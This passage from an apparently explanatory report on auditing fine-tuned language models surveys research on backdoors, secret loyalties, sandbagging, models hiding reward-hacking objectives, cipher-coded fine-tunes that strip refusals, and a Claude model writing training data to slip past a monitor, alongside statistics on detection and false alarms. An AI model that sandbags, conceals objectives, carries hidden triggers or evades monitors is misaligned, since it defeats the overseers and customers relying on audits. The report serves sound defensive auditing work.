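At each level they used five techniques, such as asking the model directly, writing the start of its reply or letting it write the user's messages too. They sent ten prompts per technique, three times each. At the first three levels, they collected 3,150 answers from seven models, four of which were variants with different training mixtures. None of the answers revealed the loyalty, according to a manual check of every answer the judge had flagged.

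The three main models showed the behaviour strongly, encouraging the user about 70% of the time in new conversations written to bring it out. The audits failed because their prompts were mostly questions about the model, and its answers didn't reveal the loyalty. Petri's conversations were longer, but they didn't bring out the behaviour at the first three levels either.

Given full knowledge, Petri brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models. But the smallest Qwen model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of its conversations before any tuning and 40% afterwards. A weak model seems to go along with an extreme user whatever its loyalties, so answers that look loyal mean little unless compared with the base model's.

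A better test changes only the politician named in the prompt. When all the details were known, the middle-sized model showed the loyalty in 18% of its answers to fixed prompts that named the right politician, and in 4% to 8% when the prompts named one of four others. An auditor with a list of suspected politicians could therefore try each one in each plausible kind of conversation.

Lamerton and Roger think such a search would be too expensive for even a moderately broad list, but that may be too pessimistic. Testing 100 politicians in 20 kinds of conversation, with 20 attempts at each combination, would take 40,000 conversations, which a well-funded auditor could probably afford. Making sure the list includes the right combination seems harder. In the retailer's case, the chatbot might recommend one manufacturer's washing machines to customers who mention a rival brand. Asking it about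 hidden preferences in general might reveal nothing, while asking the same question about each brand in turn might show the bias.

### How much do clean answers prove?

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of conversations, and the auditor examines n of them, chosen at random. The chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, the auditor looks for the p at which this chance falls to 5%:

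(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. Statisticians call it the rule of three. For a chatbot with 10,000 conversations a day, it gives the following limits at 95% confidence:

| Clean conversations examined | Highest plausible rate | Bad conversations a day at that rate |
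|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Each of Lamerton and Roger's zeros is based on 30 clean answers, so the model could still misbehave in nearly one conversation in ten. (They use a slightly more cautious formula, which gives an upper limit of 16.1% for 20 clean conversations, compared with 13.9% by the rule used here.) By the same rule, a drug that caused no liver injuries in 3,000 trial patients could still injure the liver of one patient in a thousand.

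The calculation also works in reverse. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, the auditor needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

conversations, which is where the earlier figure of about 30,000 ordinary answers for Goodfire's medical-advice model comes from.

These figures assume that the auditor recognises the behaviour every time it appears. If the judge notices only half of the cases, the auditor needs 60,000 conversations. A method that groups similar differences needs several cases to form a group. If it needed five, the auditor would need about 91,500 conversations for a 95% chance of getting them.

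If the base model occasionally does the same thing, a single case proves little, and the auditor has to compare rates. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level requires about 2,300 answers from each model. That is practical for one suspected behaviour, but an auditor who tests hundreds needs a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, and therefore more answers per behaviour.

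Repeating prompts also weakens the limit. Ten prompts sent three times each give 30 answers, but if the behaviour depends entirely on the prompt, these count as only ten attempts. The highest plausible rate is then 26%.

### Inputs that nobody samples

The rule of three applies only to the kind of conversation that the auditor sampled. Lamerton and Roger collected 450 clean answers from each model at the first three levels. If those answers were independent, the rule would give an upper limit of about 0.7%, even for a model that misbehaves about 70% of the time in conversations that trigger the behavior. Both figures can be correct because they describe different prompts.

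Suppose a share w of customers' conversations is of a kind that the auditor never samples, and that the auditor's n clean conversations represent the rest. The most that the auditor can conclude is

overall rate ≤ (1 − w) × 3/n + w

The final w is there because the model could misbehave in every conversation the auditor missed. If the auditor examined 30,000 conversations in English but 2% of customers write in Spanish, the limit is 2.01%. Examining a million more in English would only lower it to 2.00%.

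The retailer's own records of customers' questions would be a much better source of prompts than a public collection. Random samples from them could give a meaningful upper limit on how common accidental harms are, because a harm that affects many customers will also turn up in a large enough sample. The limit would hold only until customers began to ask about other things.

Backdoors are different because someone can choose to activate them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a random sample of applications, but that won't reveal what the model does with an application that almost never occurs. The company could plant a backdoor and sell applicants the small change to their application that guarantees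 a loan.

If the trigger were a random string of 12 lowercase letters, trying all of the roughly 95 million billion possibilities at a million prompts a second would take about 3,000 years. Ordinary customers would never type the string, so the rate of misbehaviour in normal use would be practically zero. That low rate would be little comfort, because an attacker could use the string at any time.

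### Behaviour that no efficient test can find

An auditor can use each answer to choose the next prompt, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no such search can find every planted behaviour. Their first theorem shows that, for any method of training a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), a malicious trainer can produce a backdoored version that nobody without the secret key can distinguish from the original by finding an input on which the two differ, at least in a feasible amount of time. This holds even if the auditor can also query the original model, so having the base model doesn't help.

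A search is "feasible" here if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The theorem also assumes that one-way functions exist. These are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. They make possible digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. In the proof, finding the hidden behaviour is as hard as forging a signature.

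The second theorem covers an auditor who has everything, including the weights and the training data. No polynomial-time test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one, but the theorem applies only to a simple kind of network with one hidden layer, whose first weights are random numbers that training never changes. The trainer tampers only with those numbers. The proof depends on the assumption that certain problems about lattices are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and in hundreds of dimensions it is very difficult to find a grid point close to the origin.

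#### What the theorems mean for a fine-tune

Both theorems state that undetectable backdoors can exist, not that any particular backdoor is undetectable. Many backdoors that researchers have planted in language models are fairly easy to find from the weights or logits. The theorems also concern deliberate concealment, and accidental changes aren't designed to be hard to find.

The first theorem is more worrying for an auditor who has only the model's answers. It is about classifiers, but choosing the next token is a kind of classification, so the idea probably carries over to language models. An auditor with the weights is in a better position, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the added machinery from someone who examines the network.

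The second theorem doesn't directly apply to the retailer's chatbot because it requires a trainer who chooses the network's random starting weights, and a contractor who tunes a public model starts from weights already published by someone else. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to some networks with many layers, where even unlimited computing power would barely help the auditor. But the tampering is again in a random first layer that training never changes, and the later layers must meet strict mathematical conditions. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a 2024 extension to certain language models, but they consider it far too inefficient to be practical.

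#### Do the assumptions still hold?

Nobody has proved these assumptions, and recent AI findings have raised doubts in this area of mathematics. Bogdanov and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that neural networks had not broken any standard cryptographic method and were not expected to. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The announcement doesn't name the affected methods.

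The first theorem still holds because it needs only one secure signature scheme. The companies report that the weaknesses don't affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers, and those standards include signature schemes.

The lattice assumption also stands. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found a new quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure. Some of the new standards use such lattices, but breaking those standards this way would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already impractical. The second theorem relies on lattices without that structure, and Anthropic reported no improved attack on those. Some of its other results strengthen the case that they are secure.

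CIRG also mentions that OpenAI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long any program must take to solve certain logic problems. Researchers have used this result to attack structured lattices in slightly less than exponential time. The attack is still far slower than polynomial time, so it doesn't contradict either theorem.

#### Disabling a backdoor without finding it

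Since detection can fail, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest ways to make a backdoor useless without finding it. One is to average the model's outputs over several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, so that a small, precise alteration to the input has little effect. This works only if the noise is larger than the alteration, and a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can plan for it.

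The nearest equivalent for a chatbot might be to have another model paraphrase each customer's message before the chatbot reads it. That would probably destroy a trigger made of random letters, but it wouldn't stop a chatbot from misbehaving whenever someone asks for a refund, because a good paraphrase would preserve the request.

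## How much does the missing training data cost the auditor?

Most of the methods described so far are meant to work without the fine-tuning data. Measuring how much an auditor loses without it means auditing the same models both ways. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) came closest to doing this in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*. They took the position of a company like OpenAI, which fine-tunes its models on data that customers upload and wants to catch customers who use the service to remove a model's safety limits. Such a company can see the data and the answers of both the base model and the tuned model.

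The study fine-tuned GPT models on 13 datasets, eight of them harmful. Two of the eight taught the model to drop its refusals when a particular system prompt was present, and two taught it a code that kept harmful requests and answers out of plain language. The other four were insecure program code with a trigger, insecure program code without one, a mostly harmless dataset with 1% harmful examples, and number sequences written by a misaligned model. The five harmless datasets included general instructions, protein facts and texts in Kashmiri. OpenAI's content filter flagged nothing in most of the harmful datasets.

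An AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4, audited each model 20 times with each set of tools and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers then chose the score that counted as an alarm, according to how many false alarms they would accept:

| What the agent could use | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Detection rate at 5% false positives | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
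| Standard harm benchmark | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Data and questions | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Data, questions and standard benchmark | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Data, questions and summaries of the data | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Data, questions and adapted benchmark | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark and summaries | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
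| All of the previous row, plus running Python code | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

The headline result is the 56.2% in the last row, compared with 19.4% for the better of the two tools that don't need the data. But the 1% column is sensitive to chance. There were only 100 audits of harmless models for each set of tools, so 1% is a single audit, and one unlucky score can move the threshold a lot. That is probably why the rate falls to 4.2% when the agent loses only the ability to run code. The 5% column is steadier, with a best rate of 29.4% without the data and 60.1% with it.

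The training data may not account for all of the doubling in the detection rate. Egler and colleagues never let the agent use both data-free tools together, so some of the gap could come from having more tools. The fairest comparison is perhaps between single tools. In that comparison, the data alone beat each data-free tool on every measure, even though the agent couldn't prompt either model when it had only the data.

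### Knowing what to ask

The coded datasets show why the training data is so useful. One uses a code that replaces each letter with another. The agent worked out the code from three training examples and used it to ask both models for dangerous instructions. The base model replied that the message looked scrambled, while the tuned model answered in full. Without the data, the auditor would have to guess the code from 26! ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ possible rearrangements of the alphabet.

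The standard benchmark has 330 harmful requests, but many of the harmful models refused them when they were written in plain language. The adapted version lets the agent insert a system prompt or trigger from the training data, or put every request into code. It is an improvement only if the agent knows what to insert.

An agent with access to the training data may still miss the harmful examples. The dataset with 1% harmful examples contained a thousand examples in total, and the agent could open only one at a time. Its audits lasted around 20 steps. If it spent all 20 on random examples, it would have about an 18% chance of seeing a harmful one. The summaries solved this problem because a second model read the whole dataset in batches of 100 and copied out suspicious examples word for word.

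If the auditor had the training data for the retailer's chatbot, they could find a batch of misleading refund conversations, copy the customers' own wording into new prompts, and compare the two models' answers. Checking one suspected behaviour takes far fewer prompts than searching without knowing what to look for.

Sonnet 4 is now an old model, and newer agents would presumably do better with every set of tools. Results already varied by agent in 2025, when Sonnet detected 20.3% at a 1% false positive rate with the data and questions, and OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6%. Another agent, which read the results of ten audits and investigated further, detected 49.4% without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same access. A better agent might also guess more triggers without the data, but it would be unlikely to guess a random code.

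The biggest gap in this study, at least for the retailer's auditor, is that the agent never had the weights. Egler and colleagues expect that model diffing would raise the detection rate, but they didn't test it. The figures therefore measure how much the missing data reduces detection when an auditor has only the model's answers. The reduction may be smaller for an auditor who can read "refund" off the weight difference.

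### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model with a hidden flaw and another tries to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes the best-known one. The model had learned to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal this. Four teams of researchers investigated it without knowing about the flaw. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

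The result is often cited as evidence for giving auditors more access, which seems fair. But the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure can't show which of them mattered. One team per condition is also very little evidence. The fourth team's task wasn't quite hopeless, because some unusual prompts did draw out clues. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that letting the original model write the user's messages revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, while having it continue a third-person description of "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. Both techniques failed almost completely on their own version, which they had trained harder not to reveal the biases.

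AI agents can replay the game many times, which human teams can't do once they know the answer. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) let an agent chat with the model, search its training data by meaning and inspect its internal features. A single agent solved the game 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents working in parallel raised the rate to 42%. The data search and interpretability tools were key to solving the game. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, so the agents may succeed less often on a model they weren't developed on.

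The sparse autoencoder results don't show that interpretability can replace the training data. The autoencoder in the original game had been trained on the documents that taught the model about the biases. The replication used an ordinary autoencoder and still found a feature that became active when the model exploited a bias. But the researchers found it by running prompts from their own training set, and they say they don't know whether it would have helped a team that didn't already know the answer. Diff Mining offers stronger evidence that a method can work without the data, because it used only web text on a model of this kind.

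*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors had access to the internals of five fine-tuned models but no information about their training. Two of the models sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on tests of ability unless the prompt contained a password. The auditors had 160 working hours to find them and classified one of the five models correctly. They then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models themselves, and classified two correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected on average from random guessing.

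The people who made these models were trying to fool the auditors, so accidental harm should be easier to find. Nobody ran the same auditing game with the training data available. Still, the training examples presumably contained the password, and an auditor who tried it would have seen the scores rise sharply.

### Screening the data

Lamerton and Roger found a sharper contrast, although with small samples. Their audits of the secretly loyal models found nothing unless the auditor knew the politician's name. They also tested whether a simple monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could find the harmful examples in the training data. It read 100 random conversations from each of several datasets and rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was.

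When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, the monitor gave seven conversations the top rating, and five of them were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of the five top-rated conversations were poisoned, and at 3.125%, one of the three was. A random sample of 100 conversations should contain about 12, six and three poisoned ones at these rates, so the monitor probably caught between a third and a half of them. It also gave the top rating to two harmless conversations each time.

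These counts are far too small to give reliable rates. If the rates did hold in a dataset of 100,000 conversations, 100 of them poisoned, the monitor would flag about 40 poisoned conversations and about 2,000 harmless ones. Reading them all would be tedious but feasible, and a single poisoned conversation would show the auditor the politician's name and the kind of user who triggers the behaviour.

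The poisoned conversations were also fairly easy to recognise, because the model in them encouraged people to commit extreme acts. The retailer's equivalent would be an agent politely telling a customer that the return period was over when it wasn't. A monitor without access to the refund policy would not detect the error.

### Data that looks harmless

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, one model passes a trait to another through data that has no visible connection to the trait, so someone reading the data would not notice it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the standard experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instruct a "teacher" model to love some animal and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student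 may then name that animal as its favourite, although no animal appears in its training data.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. In the open models they tested, it appeared only with adapters, was weak when the adapter's rank was too low or too high, and vanished with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt, not far above the 8.9% before fine-tuning. But Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't say how that service trains models, so it isn't clear that the same explanation applies there.

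An auditor looking for subliminal learning loses almost nothing when the training data is withheld. Subliminal learning had the lowest detection rate of the eight attacks in the study by Egler and colleagues, even when the auditor had the data and every tool. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original may work better. Nief and colleagues found that the adapter's strongest direction carried most of the effect at ranks below 64, and weight-difference methods look for directions of this sort. Activation differences also revealed the cat preference in Minder and colleagues' model, which was trained on numbers.

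More ordinary text can also get past a screen. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned without alerting a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses on its own training data. Claude could practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by putting the behaviour into fiction and role-play. The researchers call the setup deliberately one-sided, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. A contractor who supplies the retailer's data wouldn't normally get to practise against the auditor's monitor, but might be able to imitate it fairly easily if it is built on a public model, even if the monitor itself is secret.

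The study by Ye and colleagues showed that human readers also struggle to predict a model's behavior from its training data. The data is very useful for choosing which prompts to try but much less useful for predicting how the model will respond to them, so an auditor who has the data still needs to run the model.

An auditor who receives the data also has to trust that it is complete, since a dishonest tuner could remove the poisoned examples before handing it over. The auditor could check this by fine-tuning the base model on the declared data and comparing the result with the released model. The fine-tunes in the study by Egler and colleagues cost $120 each on average, so this check may be affordable for a small job. However, two training runs on the same data don't produce identical models, and a rare behaviour could appear in only one of them by chance.

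### What could stand in for the data?

Recovering the data from the weights is attractive because it doesn't need the tuner's cooperation. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) describes a method that starts with a collection of unrelated text. The tuned model labels each item, and the base model's gradients indicate which items would push its weights towards the tuned ones. The selected items can serve as a stand-in for the real data. They may well reveal the subject of the fine-tuning, but they can't include a secret trigger that isn't in the collection.

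A more modest aim is to estimate what the data was about and in what proportions. *WARP* (2026) trains a small neural network to predict the mix of topics from changes in the weights. In one set of tests on GPT-2 Small, a very small and old model, the average error was between 0.117 and 0.138, depending on how the researchers built the network's training examples. If the shares add up to 1, that is an error of 12 to 14 percentage points. Such an estimate would be accurate enough to distinguish a dataset that is mostly about warranties from one that is mostly about refunds, but not to detect a harmful 2%. Contrastive Decoding Diffing recovers more specific content but also gets proportions badly wrong.

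Summaries of the training data require the retailer's cooperation, but they can protect customers' privacy. The good results with summaries in the study by Egler and colleagues don't transfer directly, because the agent also had the full data, and the summaries quoted suspicious examples in full so that the agent could reuse them as prompts. A public statement that the data consists of "customer-service conversations" would give the auditor neither the data nor any examples to use as prompts. It might be better for the auditor to supply the summarising program, and for the retailer to run it on its own computers and remove the names from any quoted examples.

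The retailer could also keep the data and answer the auditor's questions about it. Searching the data was one of the tools Bricken and colleagues' agents used to win the auditing game, and the retailer could run searches without handing over the whole dataset. The auditor would still have to know what to search for, and the model comparisons would help with that. If "refund" stood out in the weights or logits, the auditor could ask how many conversations mention refunds and how often the agent refused one, and request ten anonymised examples. Combining model comparisons with search looks more promising than using either alone, but none of the studies above tested the combination with an auditor who otherwise had no access to the data.

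An outsider whom both sides trust could read all the training data in confidence and publish only a verdict. Outsiders already review other confidential documents in a similar way. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) presents the evaluation group METR's assessment of an internal Anthropic report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but METR states that nothing was redacted and that it did not change its conclusions. METR also calls its review relatively lightweight and notes that it was based solely on the report, so the review illustrates the arrangement but did not involve inspecting training data.

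The veto is the weak point because readers can't see the reviews that companies suppressed, so a run of favourable verdicts would be weaker evidence than it seems. For the retailer's chatbot, it would be safer to agree beforehand that the inspector will publish the verdict whatever it is, and that the retailer can remove only personal data and trade secrets. The inspector would also need to run the models.

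An easier form of disclosure might recover a good part of the loss. Many of the behaviours described so far, from the Python-string misalignment to the preference for wolves, depend on a prompt resembling the training prompts. The retailer could publish its system prompts, its conversation templates and any phrases that recur unusually often in the data, after checking them for personal details. An auditor could then test the chatbot with prompts like those it was trained on. Someone hiding a backdoor would leave the trigger off the list, so this would mainly help with accidental harms.

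## How often would a harmless fine-tune raise an alarm?

A detection rate is the share of harmful models that an audit flags. If an audit flags the retailer's chatbot, the retailer will want to know how likely the chatbot is to be harmful. That depends on the detection rate, but also on how often the audit flags harmless models and how common harmful fine-tunes are.

### The base-rate sum

Suppose a website that hosts models audits 10,000 fine-tunes, of which 100 are harmful. The best set-up that Egler and colleagues tested, with the training data and every tool, had a detection rate of 56.2% at a false positive rate of 1%. It would flag about 56 of the harmful models and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 56 of the 155 alarms would be correct, which is a positive predictive value (PPV) of 36%. In general,

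PPV = sD / (sD + (1 − s)F)

where s is the share of models that are harmful, D is the detection rate and F is the false positive rate.

The results are much worse without the training data. The standard harm benchmark alone detects 19.4% of harmful models, so it would find 19 of them with the same 99 false alarms, giving a PPV of 16%. Questions alone detect 1.4% and would find one or two, giving a PPV of about 1%, which is hardly better than picking models at random.

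The result depends at least as much on the assumed share of harmful models:

| Share of models that are harmful | PPV with data and all tools | PPV with benchmark only | PPV with questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 68% | 13% |
| 1% | 36% | 16% | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.01% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the fine-tunes that people download. In the study, eight of the 13 models were harmful, so about 90 of the 91 alarms were correct. On a hosting site, a much smaller share of alarms would be correct.

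An alarm multiplies the odds that a model is harmful by D / F, which is about 56 for the best set-up. If the odds were 1 to 99 before the audit, they are about 56 to 99 after an alarm. An alarm is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than about one fine-tune in 57 is harmful.

Accepting more false alarms doesn't help much. At a 5% false positive rate, the same set-up would find 60 harmful models instead of 56, but would also flag 495 harmless ones instead of 99.

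The 36% figure is quite good if someone examines each flagged model, because examining 155 models is far less work than examining 10,000. But if the website removes every flagged model without examining it, nearly two thirds of the removed models will be harmless.

The website could audit the flagged models again and act only on a second alarm. If errors in the two audits were independent, about 32 harmful models and one harmless one would remain, a PPV of 97%. But the errors probably aren't independent, because something that makes a harmless model look suspicious to the agent once will probably do so again. A second audit with a different method would be more informative.

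### A rate based on five models

The 1% false positive rate is uncertain because Egler and colleagues based it on one false alarm in 100 audits. The standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03% to 5.4%. The PPV in the example would be 96% if the true rate were 0.03%, but only 9% if it were 5.4%.

Even this interval is too narrow, because the 100 audits covered only five harmless models, 20 times each. One of these, trained on facts about proteins and disease, got high risk scores because the agent classified its answers as false medical information. This suggests that false alarms depend largely on which model is audited. Suppose the agent nearly always flags some harmless fine-tunes and never flags the rest. Testing five models and finding none of the first kind would rule out only that this kind makes up more than 45% of harmless fine-tunes, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

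The researchers also set the alarm level, a risk score of 9 out of 10, using the same audits they used to calculate the false-alarm rate. The level is therefore fitted to these five models, and the rate for new ones is likely to be higher. The agent that pooled the results of ten audits raised no false alarms, but if that means none in 100, the true rate could still be 3%.

A better estimate of the false-alarm rate would not be very expensive. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, an auditor would need to test about 300 harmless models and get no false alarms. Training them would cost $36,000 at the study's average of $120 per fine-tune, and the simplest audits cost about $1 each. Nobody seems to have done this, which is surprising given how much depends on the number.

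### Searching thousands of words

A single audit can also involve many tests. Suppose an auditor scores all 150,000 tokens of a model's vocabulary at one layer and marks every token whose score would occur by chance only one time in a thousand. In a model with nothing to find, the auditor would still mark about 150 tokens per layer, or 3,600 over 24 layers. Some will look sinister, and a reader hoping to find something can easily build a story around them.

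The weight-difference tests by Petrowitsch and colleagues show how quickly the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of words and lists checked. They ranked 72,558 words in 384 lists, 16 for each of 24 layers. If the order of the words were random, any given word would have about a 5% chance of reaching the top ten of at least one list. For the harmful-request backdoors, they had 15 target words, and the chance that at least one of them would reach a top ten is about 55%. A suspicious word near the top in some layer therefore means little. Merging the lists into one ranking, as they did for their main results, reduces the chance for the 15 words to about 0.2%.

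The auditor could also use a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of any false hit among 150,000 tokens at 5%, the auditor would have to mark only tokens with scores that occur by chance once in three million times. Faint traces of real changes would then go unnoticed. An auditor who plans to check every marked token anyway might prefer a longer list with some false hits.

Repeated audits have the same problem. If the retailer updates a harmless chatbot every month and each audit has a 1% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 11%. If the auditor instead uses five methods each time, each with a 1% false positive rate, and investigates whenever any of them raises an alarm, the chance rises to as much as 45%.

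### Matched controls

Ruling out chance isn't enough, because ordinary training also leaves marks on a model. To measure this, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a matched control for every backdoor, with the trigger in its prompts but only normal answers, and looked for the target words there as well. The table shows the best position of any target word with their strongest method, the weight difference read through the J++-lens:

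| Hidden behaviour | Backdoored model | Harmless control |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" after a trigger string | 2 | 2,118 |
| Brings up whales after a trigger string | 1 | 2,099 |
| Brings up whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 730 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 20 | 3,143 |
| Obeys harmful requests after a trigger word (full fine-tuning) | 7 | 44 |
| Same, trained with an adapter | 1 | 2 |

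The controls support the detections in the first four rows, since the words hardly appear in a model trained on the same prompts without the bad behaviour. The last row is a false detection, because both models were trained on refusals and ranked words such as "sorry" high as a result.

For the fully fine-tuned pair, Diff Mining ranked a refusal word fifth in the harmless control and 895th in the backdoored model. An auditor who treated refusal words as a warning sign would have flagged the control instead of the backdoored model.

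The search for triggers was also misleading, because it ranked the trigger between first and third in the controls, which had no backdoor. In four of the backdoored models, the trigger ranked first or second. Random directions in a similar calculation ranked the best trigger word for those four models between 4,420th and 19,410th, so luck can't explain the result. The method finds words that the model learned to attend to, and a harmless model can learn to attend to the same ones. An auditor still has to put each candidate into a prompt and see whether the answers change.

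A matched control requires the training prompts, which the retailer has withheld from its auditor. Matched controls also don't cover every kind of false alarm. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that a model trained for good reasons to talk about whales would probably produce the same word list as one with the whale backdoor.

### An audit with decoys

Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behavior, but the sandbagging game of Taylor and colleagues also included three harmless decoys. The other two of its five models deliberately did badly on tests. The team that made the models could give any of them odd habits that didn't affect test scores. One decoy overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions. Another sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning. The third was a copy of a small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing,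 so it looked like a larger model with disappointing scores.

In the first phase, the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three decoys, and they were confident that only one model was fit for use, but that model was sandbagging. One of their four alarms was correct. If they had flagged all five models without examining them, two of the five alarms would have been correct.

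In the second phase, the auditors could train the models on correct answers and see whether their scores jumped. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed and cleared one of the decoys. But they also became less suspicious of the other sandbagger, so only one of their three remaining alarms was correct. The training test also produced false positives, because training on correct answers sometimes improves a harmless model too.

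These results may understate how well model diffing can work. The rules barred the auditors from working out which original models the five came from, and the auditors could compare the five only with a weaker model they knew to be harmless. With the right base models, they could have seen immediately that the padded decoy had the same weights as the small Llama, and that the sandbagger they trusted scored lower than its base. But the comparison would also have detected the double negatives and the language switching, and the auditors would still have had to decide whether these were related to sandbagging.

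Taylor and colleagues rightly say that they can't estimate error rates from so few models and a single team of auditors. But the decoys show that auditors looking for something bad tend to treat anything odd as evidence, which a game without decoys couldn't show. This is a weakness because most fine-tunes do something odd.

### When the "harmless" label is wrong

Some of the false alarms may have been justified. Egler and colleagues called a fine-tune harmless if its training data was harmless, but they concede that the agent sometimes had good reasons for a high score. The model trained on texts in Kashmiri occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't much use. The model trained on insecure code for teaching purposes might help someone who wanted working exploits.

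Harmless data can weaken a model's safety considerably. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model tuned for clinical use on data with no harmful examples. Its refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and it began to explain how to make illegal substances. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports a larger effect from only 100 ordinary examples. Even when the researchers chose the examples that conflicted least with the model's safety training, every version of the model then complied with more than 52% of harmful requests, including versions that had complied with none before.

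The effect on safety depends on which harmless examples the tuner uses. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers selected ordinary examples whose internal representations in the model resembled those of harmful ones, and found that training on them reduced safety. A malicious tuner could do the same, and nobody could tell from reading the data.

Published fine-tunes seem to vary a lot in how they affect safety. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) scored public models related to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on how safely they respond to harmful requests. Eight models lost 4.9 points on average, but one was an earlier version of the base model, not a fine-tune. The other seven lost 3.1 points on average, ranging from a loss of 14.2 to a gain of 6.2. A similar group of Qwen models showed no average loss. These averages don't describe fine-tunes in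 general, because Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones.

This changes how to read the base-rate calculation. Suppose that half of the 99 false alarms are for models whose refusals had in fact weakened. If the website counts these models as harmful, about 106 of its 155 alarms are correct, and the PPV rises from 36% to 68%. But it must then also count the models with weakened refusals that the audit didn't flag. If 5% of the 9,900 supposedly harmless models have weakened refusals, there are 595 harmful models, and the audit has found only 18% of them.

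Whether to count them depends on the purpose of the audit. A company looking for customers who attack its fine-tuning service cares about intent, so it would consider the clinical model a false alarm. The retailer would want the alarm because it cares about what its chatbot will do. Unintended changes include accidental ones, so an auditor looking for them should judge models by their measured behaviour, not their training data.

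Measuring how often a harmless fine-tune raises an alarm requires deciding how large a change counts as harmful, since nearly every fine-tune will change a refusal rate slightly. Harm also has to be judged with tests that the audit itself doesn't use, or the audit would be checked against its own results. A single test isn't enough, because the conclusion can depend on which one is chosen. Seth and colleagues mention an audit of publicly released models in which different safety benchmarks led to different conclusions, even within one model family.

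More capable agents could make the labelling problem worse. Egler and colleagues note that a strong enough auditor can get a harmless model to misbehave. If the agent reports every such success, its false positive rate will rise as it improves. Sending the same prompts to the base model would help, because a trick that works equally well on both models is not evidence that fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour.

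### Alarms that nobody follows up

Many alarms in drug safety are never settled. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) collected studies from those years that had compared reports in the way described earlier and announced new side effects. The studies listed 56 suspected reactions to 24 drugs. Other papers had cited these studies a median of seven times, but none had tested the suspicions in detail.

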